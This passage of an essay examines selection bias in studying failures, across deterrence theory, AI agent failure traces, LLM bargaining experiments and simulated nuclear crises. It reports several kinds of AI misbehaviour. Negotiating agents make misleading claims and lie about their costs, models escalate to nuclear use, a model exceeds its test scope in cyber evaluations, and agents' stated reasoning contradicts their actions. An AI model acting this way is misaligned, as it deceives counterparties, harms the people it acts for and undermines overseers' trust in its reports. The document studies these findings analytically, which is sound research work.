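When the attacker has full knowledge, the chance of war rises throughout, so the fall in the middle column comes from the attacker's uncertainty. At v = 0, that uncertainty accounts for about 17 of the 25 percentage points.

A researcher who doesn't know which column applies may give the wrong cause for the wars. Suppose all her cases have v = 0, and half end in the status quo, a quarter in capitulation and a quarter in war. The original payoffs fit these figures perfectly if attackers know only the odds. But the figures fit just as well if attackers know exactly what defenders will do and, on average, value capitulation, war and the status quo equally. Better information would have prevented most of the wars in the first case but none in the second, where attackers also look much more willing to fight.

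Cases with different values of v could settle the question. Under the second reading, the war rate would rise from 8% at v = −1 to 49% at v = 2, instead of rising and then falling. But the researcher would need enough cases at each value of v to see the shape of the curve, and a measure of the defender's resolve that was not inferred from how the crisis ended.

Even with the right curve, the researcher can't estimate private information and the size of the stakes separately. The errors have no natural unit, so the researcher fixes their variance, usually at 1, and measures every payoff against it. If all the payoffs in the first example doubled, the chance of war at v = 1 would fall from 21% to about 3%. Halving the standard deviation of both errors, so that each side knew more about the other, would have the same effect. So if the estimated coefficients are larger in one group of disputes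 than in another, the parties in that group may have cared more or known more about each other, and the estimates can't show which.

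## What is lost when AI agent failures are studied without successes?

Historians of deterrence have to guess at disputes that left no record. Developers of AI agents could avoid much of this difficulty because they can record every run, successful or not. Even so, several prominent studies of why agents fail begin with a collection of failed runs on tasks such as answering a research question or fixing a bug. These studies show how the same selection errors can arise in records of agents, but none of them tests how leaving out negotiations that ended in agreement would change conclusions about agents that negotiate.

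### How researchers have sampled failed runs

An agent works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading the results, and the record of these steps is called a trajectory or trace. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies seven systems in which several language-model agents work together. It presents a set of 1,642 traces and MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, such as repeating steps and confirming a bad result. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, and the researchers seem not to have filtered the traces by outcome, so the set probably includes many successes. But a list of failure modes doesn't by itself show whether any of them is rarer in successful runs.

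*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark that includes only failed runs, 184 in total, from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators named the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced 95 failures, 88 from Who&When and 7 from the MAST traces, back to the point where the error entered. They had no successful runs for comparison. One of the MAST runs turned out to have the correct final answer, and they left it out of their statistics on outcomes.

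Larger collections of failures mainly make the list of failure types more complete. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a taxonomy based on 3,211 failed trajectories. A random sample of 50 was enough to recover all the broad categories, and 500 recovered 95% of the 26 detailed labels.

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 coding runs, of which 1,184 failed and 610 succeeded. They used the successes to examine how agents recover from serious errors. They also tested a monitor that reads the beginning of a run and predicts whether the agent can still recover. The test used 300 failed and 300 successful runs, so it could reveal false alarms as well as missed failures.

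### Locating an error and explaining failure

If an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the rest of the run on an irrelevant page, an investigator can tell from the trace which step caused the failure. To learn whether clicking wrong links raises the risk of failure, she also needs to know how often agents do it in runs that succeed.

Even a single failure is hard to explain, because an agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that one failure may reflect a real defect, chance, a condition in the environment or a combination of these. Suppose an investigator corrects step 12, restarts the agent from there, and it succeeds. If it would have succeeded in 60% of restarts without the correction, this success is weak evidence that step 12 caused the failure. The investigator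 would have to restart the agent many times with and without the correction and compare the success rates.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) shows how much comparing failures with successes can change the answer to the question about risk. It reports how often MAST's failure modes appeared in failed traces and in successful ones, for agents diagnosing faults in computer systems. The figures below are for two modes with the model Gemini 3 Flash.

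| Failure mode | Failed traces | Successful traces | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | 71% | 59% | 1.7 |
| Incorrect verification | 66% | 14% | 12 |

Agents repeat steps in most successful runs but seldom verify incorrectly in them. Someone who read only the failures would not see this difference, and would probably try to fix step repetition first because it is slightly more common there than incorrect verification.

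The high odds ratio for incorrect verification still doesn't explain much, because an agent that wrongly confirms its own diagnosis has almost failed by definition. It doesn't show why the diagnosis was wrong. Wang and colleagues found incorrect verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs, and the original errors were of five different kinds. In 16 of these runs an agent had made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in another 16 an agent had made something up.

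### Evidence that nobody used

In Wang and colleagues' study, 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%) already contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared. In 60 of these 68 runs, no agent acted on evidence it had received. In one case, a verifier noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

Interpreting the 72% requires the same figure for runs in which agents made a serious error and still succeeded, which the 95 failures cannot provide. If 72% of those successful runs also contained contradicting evidence, runs with such evidence would be just as likely to recover from an error as runs without it. If the figure were 95%, they would be more likely to recover, and if it were 30%, they would be less likely.

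The share of cases in which nobody acted on the evidence is even harder to interpret, because an agent that notices and corrects its error will often succeed, and successful runs are not in the sample. The invented figures below describe two systems, each with 1,000 runs that contain an error and evidence against it.

| | Agents use the evidence | Of these, fail | Agents ignore it | Of these, fail | Share of failures in which agents ignored it |
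|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 720 | 36 | 280 | 252 | 88% |
| System B | 120 | 60 | 880 | 440 | 88% |

In system A, agents use the evidence most of the time, and doing so cuts the risk of failure from 90% to 5%. In system B, agents rarely use the evidence, and it doesn't help when they do. A study of failures alone would find that agents had not used the evidence in 88% of failures in both systems.

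Wang and colleagues also report that agents responded to a problem in 34 runs but never fully removed the error. This follows almost entirely from how the researchers chose the error to study. In each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any fault that agents had fully repaired. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than Who&When's annotators had, usually because the annotators had marked a real error that the agents later fixed.

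Data on successes is also needed to judge the remedy. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the neglected evidence would have reached 74% of the failures. Suppose a system fails in 200 of 1,000 runs and a judge flags 148 of those failures. If the judge also flags 10% of the successful runs, 65% of its warnings will be right. If it flags 74% of the successful runs, only 20% will be right, which is no better than picking runs at random. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rerun the agents with any of the proposed controls.

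Hindsight may also have affected the count of contradictions, because Claude, the language model that annotated the runs, was told to trace the cause of a failure. Giving it both successful and failed runs without revealing the outcomes would show how often it finds neglected evidence in successful runs.

### A comparison with successes can still mislead

Coding agents provide the clearest example, but they also show that adding successes is not always enough. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared failed and successful attempts at fixing software bugs. Failed trajectories were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer, depending on the agent and the set of tasks. One might conclude that developers should stop an agent once it has taken unusually many steps.

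*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) re-examined how attempt length relates to failure, using 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents that had nearly all attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed attempts were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents also took more steps on harder tasks, where they failed more often. When different agents were compared on the same task, successful attempts were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. They were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The other 84 tasks allowed no comparison because every agent had the same outcome.

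Comparing agents on the same task removes differences in difficulty but not differences between agents, so it doesn't show that longer attempts are better. Suppose a careful agent and a hasty agent each attempt an easy task and a hard task 100 times. The careful agent takes 30 steps on the easy task and solves it 90% of the time, and takes 60 steps on the hard task and solves it 40% of the time. The hasty agent takes 24 steps on the easy task and solves it 70% of the time, and takes 50 steps on the hard task and solves it 10% of the time.

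| Comparison | Average steps, successes | Average steps, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, both tasks | 39.2 | 55.7 |
| Hasty agent, both tasks | 27.3 | 43.5 |
| Easy task, both agents | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Hard task, both agents | 58.0 | 54.0 |

As in the real data, each agent's failed attempts are longer than its successful ones, but on each task the failed attempts are shorter. Yet length has no effect in this example, because each agent always takes the same number of steps on any one task. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher would need repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one attempt for each combination of agent and task, so they call length an ambiguous signal.

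Mehtiyev and Assunção have more confidence in what agents do with their steps. Agents that read more code before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents). So did agents that spent more of their steps on testing (0.50), although one agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing. These correlations have the same weakness as the comparison on a single task, because a stronger underlying model may both read more before editing and write better fixes. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the model was the main influence on both behaviour and success.

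The successes were more useful for ruling out the size of the change as an explanation for failure. Every agent failed 12 tasks that required changing at most ten lines in a single file. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared these with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent had solved, and the average size of the change was nearly the same, 4.75 lines for the failed tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones. Their own explanation, which is plausible but based only on reading the failed attempts, is that in 10 of the 12 tasks the best agents misjudged which part of the program to change or how much of it, often treating a symptom instead of the underlying fault.

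### Learning from successful runs and from failed ones

Some researchers have tried to find the fatal step by learning what success looks like. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a method called OAT on 100 successful runs and no failures. It represents each step as a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal state, and learns how these numbers change over a successful run. Given a failed run, it predicts the numbers for each step and scores the step by its squared distance from the prediction:

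eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the actual representation of step t and ĥₜ is the predicted one. OAT flags the steps with the highest scores, or those above a threshold set from other successful runs. In the July 2026 study, OAT found erroneous steps more accurately than methods that have a large language model read the trace, and ran at least 200 times faster.

An unusual step can be harmless, and many successful runs can share a harmful habit. Suppose an agent skips a safety check in half of 1,000 runs, and fails in 60% of those runs and 20% of the others. Of the 600 successful runs, 200 will lack the check. A method trained on the successful runs would probably treat skipping the check as normal, even though the agent fails three times as often when it skips it.

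In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026), Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues objected that a method trained only on successes has no examples of failure to learn from. Someone also has to verify the successful runs, which may become outdated as agents change. The researchers' method, SOAP, learns from failed runs in which nobody has marked the error. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so SOAP can learn the common pattern and look for steps that fit it poorly. It also raises the score of an earlier step when suspicious later steps depend on it, because one wrong click can lead to a series of more conspicuous mistakes.

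With the same underlying model, SOAP picked the decisive step in 48% of the automatically generated Who&When runs it was tested on, and OAT did so in 17%. On the hand-crafted runs, SOAP picked it in 34% and OAT in 10%, but this comparison used only 29 test runs at a time. SOAP's developers chose its settings with the help of some runs in which annotators had marked the error, whereas they ran OAT with the settings OAT's developers had recommended.

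SOAP compares the steps of a failed run with one another, so it can't measure the effect of features that every step shares, such as the difficulty of the task or the agent's instructions. Measuring how those features affect the risk of failure requires runs with different outcomes across which the features vary, so SOAP's success doesn't mean that failures alone are enough to explain failure.

### What a review of failed negotiations would miss

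In all of these studies, the agents had a task to complete, and failure was a bad result. Negotiating agents want different things, and walking away may be right if no deal would suit both. The failure taxonomy closest to this setting is in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which covers agents that act for different people or organisations and hold private information. Several MAST modes, including step repetition, do not arise there because they require agents to share a process. Other modes arise only when agents are separate, such as one agent never discovering what another can do.

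Suppose a company keeps records of its purchasing agent's failed negotiations but deletes those that ended in agreement. Reviewers read 100 of the failures and see the agent refusing to raise its offer, so they blame its firmness and instruct it to concede sooner. But the agent may have been equally firm in many of the deleted negotiations, where the seller gave way. Sellers who knew it was firm may also have opened with a lower price or avoided a dispute, as the challengers facing firm defenders did in the entry model. If so, the new instruction could lead sellers to demand more, leaving the company with worse deals and no fewer breakdowns.

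The reviewers will also find private information in nearly every failed transcript. As in the offer model, adding the settlements would not reveal its effect if both sides were equally ignorant in every negotiation, so the reviewers would need negotiations in which the agents had been told each other's limits. Unlike historians, they can read their own agent's instructions and see exactly what a breakdown was worth to it, but they can't do this for the seller's agent if it belongs to another company.

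Threats in the failed transcripts may make the agent look aggressive, but it would look less so if similar threats had also preceded settlements. It would be stronger evidence of aggression if the agent refused a final offer that was better for it than a breakdown. A single transcript can show such a refusal, but the agent may have refused by mistake.

Suppose an agent receives a final offer in each of 1,000 negotiations. Half of the offers are better for it than a breakdown and half are worse. It misjudges 10% of each, so it wrongly refuses 50 good offers and wrongly accepts 50 bad ones. Reviewers who read only the failed transcripts see all 50 wrong refusals and none of the wrong acceptances. An aggressive agent might also refuse 50 good offers, but it would have no particular reason to accept bad ones. The reviewers would need the settlements to tell whether the agent is aggressive or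 error-prone.

### Failures chosen by evaluators and by incident reports

Evaluators can create a failure-only sample by choosing scenarios that produce failures, even if they delete nothing. Suppose an evaluator runs agent A once in each of 1,000 negotiation scenarios, all with a 5% chance of breakdown. About 50 break down, and she keeps those 50 as a test of hostile behaviour. Agent A has failed every scenario in the test, but if she ran it again, it would fail only two or three. If she gives the test to agent B, which is equally prone to breakdown, B will also fail two or three, and its results will look far better than A's original ones.

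This error comes from chance, so running both agents again would correct it. But if the chosen scenarios really are harder, for instance because the bargaining range is narrow, both agents will keep failing more often than in ordinary negotiations. Choosing such scenarios makes sense when looking for a rare weakness, but the resulting breakdown rate applies only to those scenarios.

Evaluators also decide what counts as an agent's failure. Wang and colleagues found that a model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs in Who&When. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the coordinator. Zhao and colleagues instead excluded 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of faults in the surrounding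 software. Excluding them suits a study of agents' behaviour, but an estimate of how often a deployed system fails would have to include them.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that the structure of collaboration affects which failures people can observe and trace to a source. Wang and colleagues' figures fit this. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 41% of failed runs in a system whose coordinator keeps a progress log, compared with 25% in a system of a different design. The first system's runs were also much longer, so the log may not explain the whole difference.

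Incident reports depend on even more choices, because someone has to notice a breakdown, connect it to an AI agent and decide to report it. A negotiation that nearly collapsed and then settled may leave nothing to report. Breakdowns with threats may also attract more attention than those without. Suppose 100 of 1,000 breakdowns involved a threat, and people report half of these but only 2% of the other 900. The reports will describe 50 breakdowns with a threat and 18 without, so threats will appear in 74% of the reports but only 10% of the breakdowns. Reports could instead understate how often threats occur if companies keep their most embarrassing breakdowns private.

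Adding a random sample of settlements, as in a case-control study, would not correct for selective reporting of breakdowns. If 10% of settlements involved a threat, the same share as among all breakdowns, threats would make no difference to the risk of breakdown. But comparing the reported breakdowns with the settlements would still give an odds ratio of 25.

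## What do bargaining experiments show when every episode is kept?

An experimenter sets the payoffs, decides what each side knows and records every episode, including those in which nothing happens, so she doesn't depend on anyone to report a breakdown. She can therefore measure selection that historians of deterrence can only infer.

### Students in a crisis game

In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Tingley and Wang 2010), 96 students played almost 3,000 rounds of a crisis game much like Fearon's. A challenger started a dispute or stayed out, a defender resisted or gave way, and a challenger who met resistance fought or backed down. Before each round, a computer assigned the roles and gave each player a private value for fighting, drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The players' resolve was therefore random, but they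 chose whether to have a dispute.

A challenger gained 0.5 if the defender gave way, and a fight was worth 0.5 plus the player's private value. A challenger who backed down lost 0.1 in some sessions and 0.3 in others. With the smaller loss, bluffing risks so little that in theory every challenger enters, so a defender learns nothing from entry. With the larger loss, only challengers with a private value above −0.72 should enter, about two-thirds of them. After each move, the students estimated their opponent's private value and earned more for accurate estimates.

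| | Backing down costs 0.1 | Backing down costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Challengers who enter: average value in theory | 0 | 0.94 |
| Challengers who entered: actual average value | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Defenders' average estimate after entry | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Challengers who stayed out: actual average value | −1.80 | −1.87 |
| Defenders' average estimate after no entry | −1.16 | −1.44 |

The average value of all challengers was about zero, so the second row shows a selection effect. Raising the cost of backing down increased the average resolve of the challengers who entered, although the population hadn't changed.

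Defenders' estimates after entry moved in the predicted direction, but by 0.19 instead of 0.94. Most of the shortfall came from the challengers, who didn't sort themselves as sharply as predicted. The averages imply that about 80% of them entered at the lower cost and 71% at the higher one. Given who entered, the defenders' estimates were nearly right.

They were less accurate about challengers who stayed out, overestimating their values by 0.4 to 0.6. Challengers made a similar mistake about defenders who gave way, whose average value was about −1.9. A third of the challengers' estimates were exactly zero, as if giving way had revealed nothing. Players saw the peaceful rounds as well as the confrontations, but still learned too little from them.

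### Two studies with hardly any failures

In some bargaining experiments, AI agents agree so often that a collection of failures would contain very few cases. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who privately knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller over a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, in which each model played both sides, 98.9% ended in agreement and 24 failed.

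The reported rates imply that about 23 of the 24 failures involved the weakest of three tiers of models, and that 19 involved a low-demand buyer. Liang and Xu assigned a third of the negotiations to each tier and half to each type of buyer, so we can calculate failure rates from these counts. Negotiations with low-demand buyers failed 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for high-demand buyers. The buyer had private information in all 24 failures and all 2,136 agreements, so this experiment can't show whether private information made failure more likely.

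The agents also accepted bad deals much more often than they failed to agree, so someone who read only the 24 failures might wrongly conclude that their main mistake was stubbornness. In 138 negotiations, an agent accepted a contract on which it should have expected to lose money, although its instructions told it to refuse. The buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue in 109 of these cases, and the seller accepted less than its costs in the other 29. Failed deals accounted for only 24% of the value the agents missed, while 63% came from poor terms in deals that still benefited both sides.

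All 720 negotiations in which the strongest models played themselves ended in agreement, as did all 1,440 between the strongest models of different companies, so there were no failures to study. But the models divided the gains very differently. The buyer got 38% when GPT-5.2 played both sides and 91% when Qwen3-Max did.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) varied who had private information. They ran 1,600 negotiations over everyday goods such as rice and soap, using five models. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they traded once the buyer's price at least matched the seller's. In one condition, both agents knew each other's price limit. In the other three, the buyer, the seller or both knew only the range containing the other's limit. Deal rates were between 97.5% and 100% for every model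 and condition, which implies about 11 failures in total.

At least one side lacked information in three of the four conditions, so most failures would be expected there even if private information had no effect. Those conditions produced nine of the 11 failures. The failure rate was 0.75% with private information (9 of 1,200) and 0.5% without it (2 of 400), and 11 failures are too few to establish a difference. Private information may have done little harm here because the two ranges never overlapped, so even an uninformed agent could work out that a profitable deal existed.

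Private information had a large effect on the price. Agents who knew both sides' limits did worse than agents who didn't, the opposite of what bargaining theory suggests. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, the seller got 29% of the gains if only the seller knew both limits, and 68% if only the buyer did. The other four models showed the same pattern. Uninformed agents opened with a price beyond the other side's limit in about two-thirds of negotiations, whereas informed agents opened more modestly and conceded more.

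The informed agents also tended to mislead. A language model acting as judge gave them average honesty scores of 1.0 to 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. Nearly all the negotiations behind these scores ended in a deal, so finding misleading claims in the transcript of a failed negotiation doesn't show that they caused the failure. The misleading claims also didn't win the informed agents a better price.

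Training did affect how often negotiations failed. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible in both roles, the agents bargained more aggressively and their total gains fell. Any deal in this game captures the whole available gain, so the fall means more negotiations broke down. As in the offer model, a party that only wants a better price may accept some risk of no deal, so the agents needn't have learned to want conflict.

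### More information and fewer trades

In the offer model, breakdowns disappeared once A knew enough about B's costs. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that telling AI agents more about each other could instead prevent trades. They tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in three kinds of market.

One experiment was an auction in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 captured 95% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64% when they knew every exact value and cost. Total gains were lower with exact information for nine of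 the ten models. The auction still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and the seller's cost is $20. Both know they could share $60, but neither knows how much the other will demand. If the buyer bids $40 and the seller asks for $60, they don't trade. Private information about values can't explain this failure, because both sides know both values. The same models had demanded less when they didn't know each other's values, but someone who saw only the failed trades wouldn't know that and might blame the agents' greed.

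When two agents bargained over one item, exact information could have the opposite effect on agreement. With a limit of four messages, it raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, or from 21 to 28 of 30 negotiations. The researchers also measured how evenly the agents shared the gains. For a price p, a buyer's value v and a seller's cost c, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

An equal split scores 1. The average score among agreements fell from 0.84 (about a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (about 94–6). The seven additional agreements can't account for this drop, because even if they had all scored zero and the other 21 had stayed the same, the average would have been 0.63. Counting failures would make full disclosure look like an improvement, although it made the deals much more one-sided.

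### Breakdowns after both sides had agreed

Some negotiations failed after both agents had accepted a price. In 13 cases, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept an offer that would have left it worse off than no deal. The experiment's software blocked all 13 trades, and both sides got nothing.

In one of the 13 cases, the seller's cost was 35 and the item was worth 41.4 to the buyer. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, and the seller came down to 55. The buyer accepted, although in its private explanation it calculated a loss of 13.6 and recommended rejecting the offer. The explanation contradicted the decision in 11 of the cases. In the other two, it wrongly described the deal as profitable.

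In these breakdowns, an agent made a mistake and a safeguard blocked it. Nobody refused to settle, so neither resolve nor aggression was the cause. The mistake may be less common in other settings, since Erdogan and colleagues asked all the models to use little reasoning. It occurred in 8 of 90 negotiations when Sonnet knew nothing specific about the other side, in 5 of 90 when Sonnet knew that a profitable price existed, and never when Sonnet had exact information. A researcher who knew only which negotiations had failed could wrongly conclude from this pattern that private information affected the willingness to settle.

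A loss-making contract can count as an agreement or a breakdown, depending on whether the software allows it. Liang and Xu allowed such contracts and counted them as agreements. If they had blocked all 138, failures in their main set would have risen from 24 to 162, or from 1.1% to 7.5%, without any agent behaving differently.

Another negotiation is harder to classify. A Sonnet seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost, although it had calculated a profit of 2.6 in its private explanation. The buyer raised its offer to 26, close to its own limit of 26.6, but the seller refused, giving up a profit of 3.6. An aggressive party might do this, but the seller may also have kept to its earlier bluff or made an error at the end. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

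### Escalation and signalling in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

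The models differed in how often they did what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than announced 70% of the time. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time overall and went further than announced at both low and high levels. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. Payne points out that a model that seems safe in one setting may therefore be dangerous in another.

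No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they may see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules discouraged concessions, so refusing to concede is weak evidence of aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A game could end in surrender but not in a negotiated settlement, so a concession gave up ground without bringing an agreement closer.

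The games also show that outcomes can be misleading about intent. Payne gave each nuclear-level action a small chance of escalating by accident, and only the side responsible learned that it was an accident. GPT-5.2 launched all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of an accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a more limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini launched such a war only once, but deliberately. A list of outcomes would make GPT-5.2 look like the more extreme of the two, and Payne himself writes in a footnote that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war.

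### A game in which agents could keep the peace

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), the agents could avoid war altogether. In each period they chose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. From best to worst, an agent's possible outcomes were attacking alone, peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 in each of four conditions, with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

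| Condition | Wars in 80 games | Wars with one attacker | Wars with more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 52 | 25 | 27 |
| The same, with public messages | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 65 | 14 | 51 |
| Two agents, known length of ten periods | 80 | 28 | 52 |

Across all the games, mutual attacks fell from 27 without messages to 7 with them, while the number of lone attacks hardly changed. The share of wars with a lone attacker therefore rose from 48% to 79%, and someone who studied only the wars might conclude that messages encourage surprise attacks.

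Chupilkin infers that communication is especially effective against mutual first strikes, but their fall from 27 to 7 could simply reflect each agent attacking about half as often. Individual agents attacked 79 times without messages and 41 times with them. If two agents choose independently, halving each one's chance of attacking cuts the chance that both attack to a quarter, which almost exactly matches the fall in mutual strikes.

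The content of the messages also cannot explain most of the increase in peace. Agents could read each other's messages only in the period after they were sent, but 51 of the 52 wars without messages and 33 of the 34 wars with them began in the first period. The prospect of communicating, or the change in the instructions, must have made the agents more peaceful before they read any messages.

Claude Sonnet never attacked in the first two conditions, but all 20 of its games ended in war when it knew there would be exactly ten periods. Both agents would still have preferred lasting peace to mutual attack, but each had a reason to attack first, which is a form of the commitment problem. Judged only by those 20 games, Sonnet would look at least as warlike as GPT-5, which went to war in 96% of its games across all conditions.

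### Assigned and chosen disputes

Payne's agents couldn't avoid a dispute, because every game began in a crisis and the design made one side the aggressor. Like immediate deterrence, the 25% rate of de-escalation therefore concerns behavior within a crisis. It doesn't show how often these models would start a crisis if they could leave things as they were. Chupilkin's games come closer to measuring that, but his agents had nothing to negotiate over, and their instructions ranked attacking alone as the best outcome.

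Assigning a dispute also changes who takes part in it. The firm defenders in the entry model resist 80% of the time. An experimenter could either let the 300 potential challengers decide whether to enter or make all of them challenge.

| Out of 300 potential challengers | Challengers choose | Experimenter assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | 125 | 300 |
| Meet resistance and back down | 0 | 80 |
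| Meet resistance and fight | 100 | 160 |
| Share who back down after meeting resistance | 0% | 33% |

Fights are more common when disputes are assigned, but resistance also appears to work better. Both differences arise because the less determined challengers can no longer stay out.

Assigning disputes is useful for studying what happens inside a crisis. The softer defenders also made a third of the challengers they resisted back down, so an experiment with assigned disputes would correctly show that resistance worked equally well for both kinds of defender. But it would leave out the 175 challenges that firmness prevents when challengers can choose whether to start a dispute. Tingley and Wang could study both stages because they assigned the private values at random and let the players decide whether to enter.

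Payne suggests that the taboo on using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because we have seen only crises that ended without nuclear use. His simulation has a different limitation, because governments avoid many crises altogether and his agents could not.

### How the choice of scenarios affects the results

Experimenters also choose what there is to bargain over. In the two-party negotiations of all three studies, some deal could always benefit both sides, so refusing every deal was never the right choice. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 negotiations offer no price acceptable to both sides. An agent that reached agreement in 99% of the 1,000 would make at least 190 deals that left one side worse off. The high agreement rates in these studies therefore don't show that the agents can tell when to refuse.

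Selection can also return when researchers examine only part of a complete record. Erdogan and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's final possible offers in negotiations limited to six messages. With exact information, it demanded more than before in 13 of 17 of these offers, compared with 2 of 5 when it knew only that a profitable price existed. But information also affected which negotiations lasted that long, as the researchers acknowledge, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Counting all 30 negotiations in each condition avoids this problem. GPT-5.1 made a late increase in 13 of 30 with exact information and in 2 of 30 without it. This comparison shows the overall effect of information on late increases, but not how much of that effect came from the approaching deadline.

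### Stated reasons

AI agents' written reasoning seems to provide a record of why each side acted, which historians of July 1914 lacked. Chupilkin sorted the agents' private explanations by type of argument. The agents reasoned backwards from the last period in 27% of explanations when they knew the length of the game, compared with 1% in the basic version. GPT-5 explained one attack as a way to avoid the worst outcome, which suggests caution more than a taste for conflict.

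But the instructions asked for the action first, then the message and then the reasoning. If the models answered in that order, they wrote each explanation after choosing an action. Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as a transparent view of what led to the decision.

Payne tried to avoid this problem by having the agents assess the situation and predict the opponent's move before choosing an action. The software then added this text to the instructions for the decision. He found some consistency between what the agents wrote and what they did. Claude, for example, described strategic nuclear threats as its limit and never went beyond them. But in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often noted that its position was getting worse and still chose restraint. Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the reasoning caused the action, since the same tendency in the model could have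 produced both.

In 11 of the 13 loss-making trades in Erdogan and colleagues' study, the buyer or seller wrote that it should reject the offer but accepted it anyway. A researcher who relied on those explanations would have wrongly recorded 11 refusals.

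## How should an evaluation be built to find the cause of a breakdown?

Agents' written explanations are weak evidence of why a negotiation failed, so an evaluator has to infer the cause from how the breakdown rate changes with the conditions. Keeping better records takes the least effort, so it is the best place to start. Other methods take more work because they require new episodes, but they can correct errors that better records cannot reveal.

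### Recording every episode

The log should cover every episode in which a dispute could have arisen, including those in which an agent declined to start one, gave way or settled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives an example from outside bargaining. During cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth. Someone with only those nine transcripts could describe what the model did but couldn't work out how often it happened.

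The log should also separate what each agent knew before its first move from what it learned later. Suppose sellers reveal their true limit only when talks are going badly. Buyers who learned the limit would then fail to reach a deal more often than buyers who didn't, even if knowing it helps. If the log shows when each agent learned each fact, the evaluator can compare buyers by what they knew at the start.

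A complete log can still contain false entries. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own records of 1,855 games between seven models. One type of game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Some models used up their output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the software recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 78% of Kimi K2's moves. In the original records, cooperation across all models fell from 90% to 76% over the game, but with the empty answers excluded, it never dropped below 89%.

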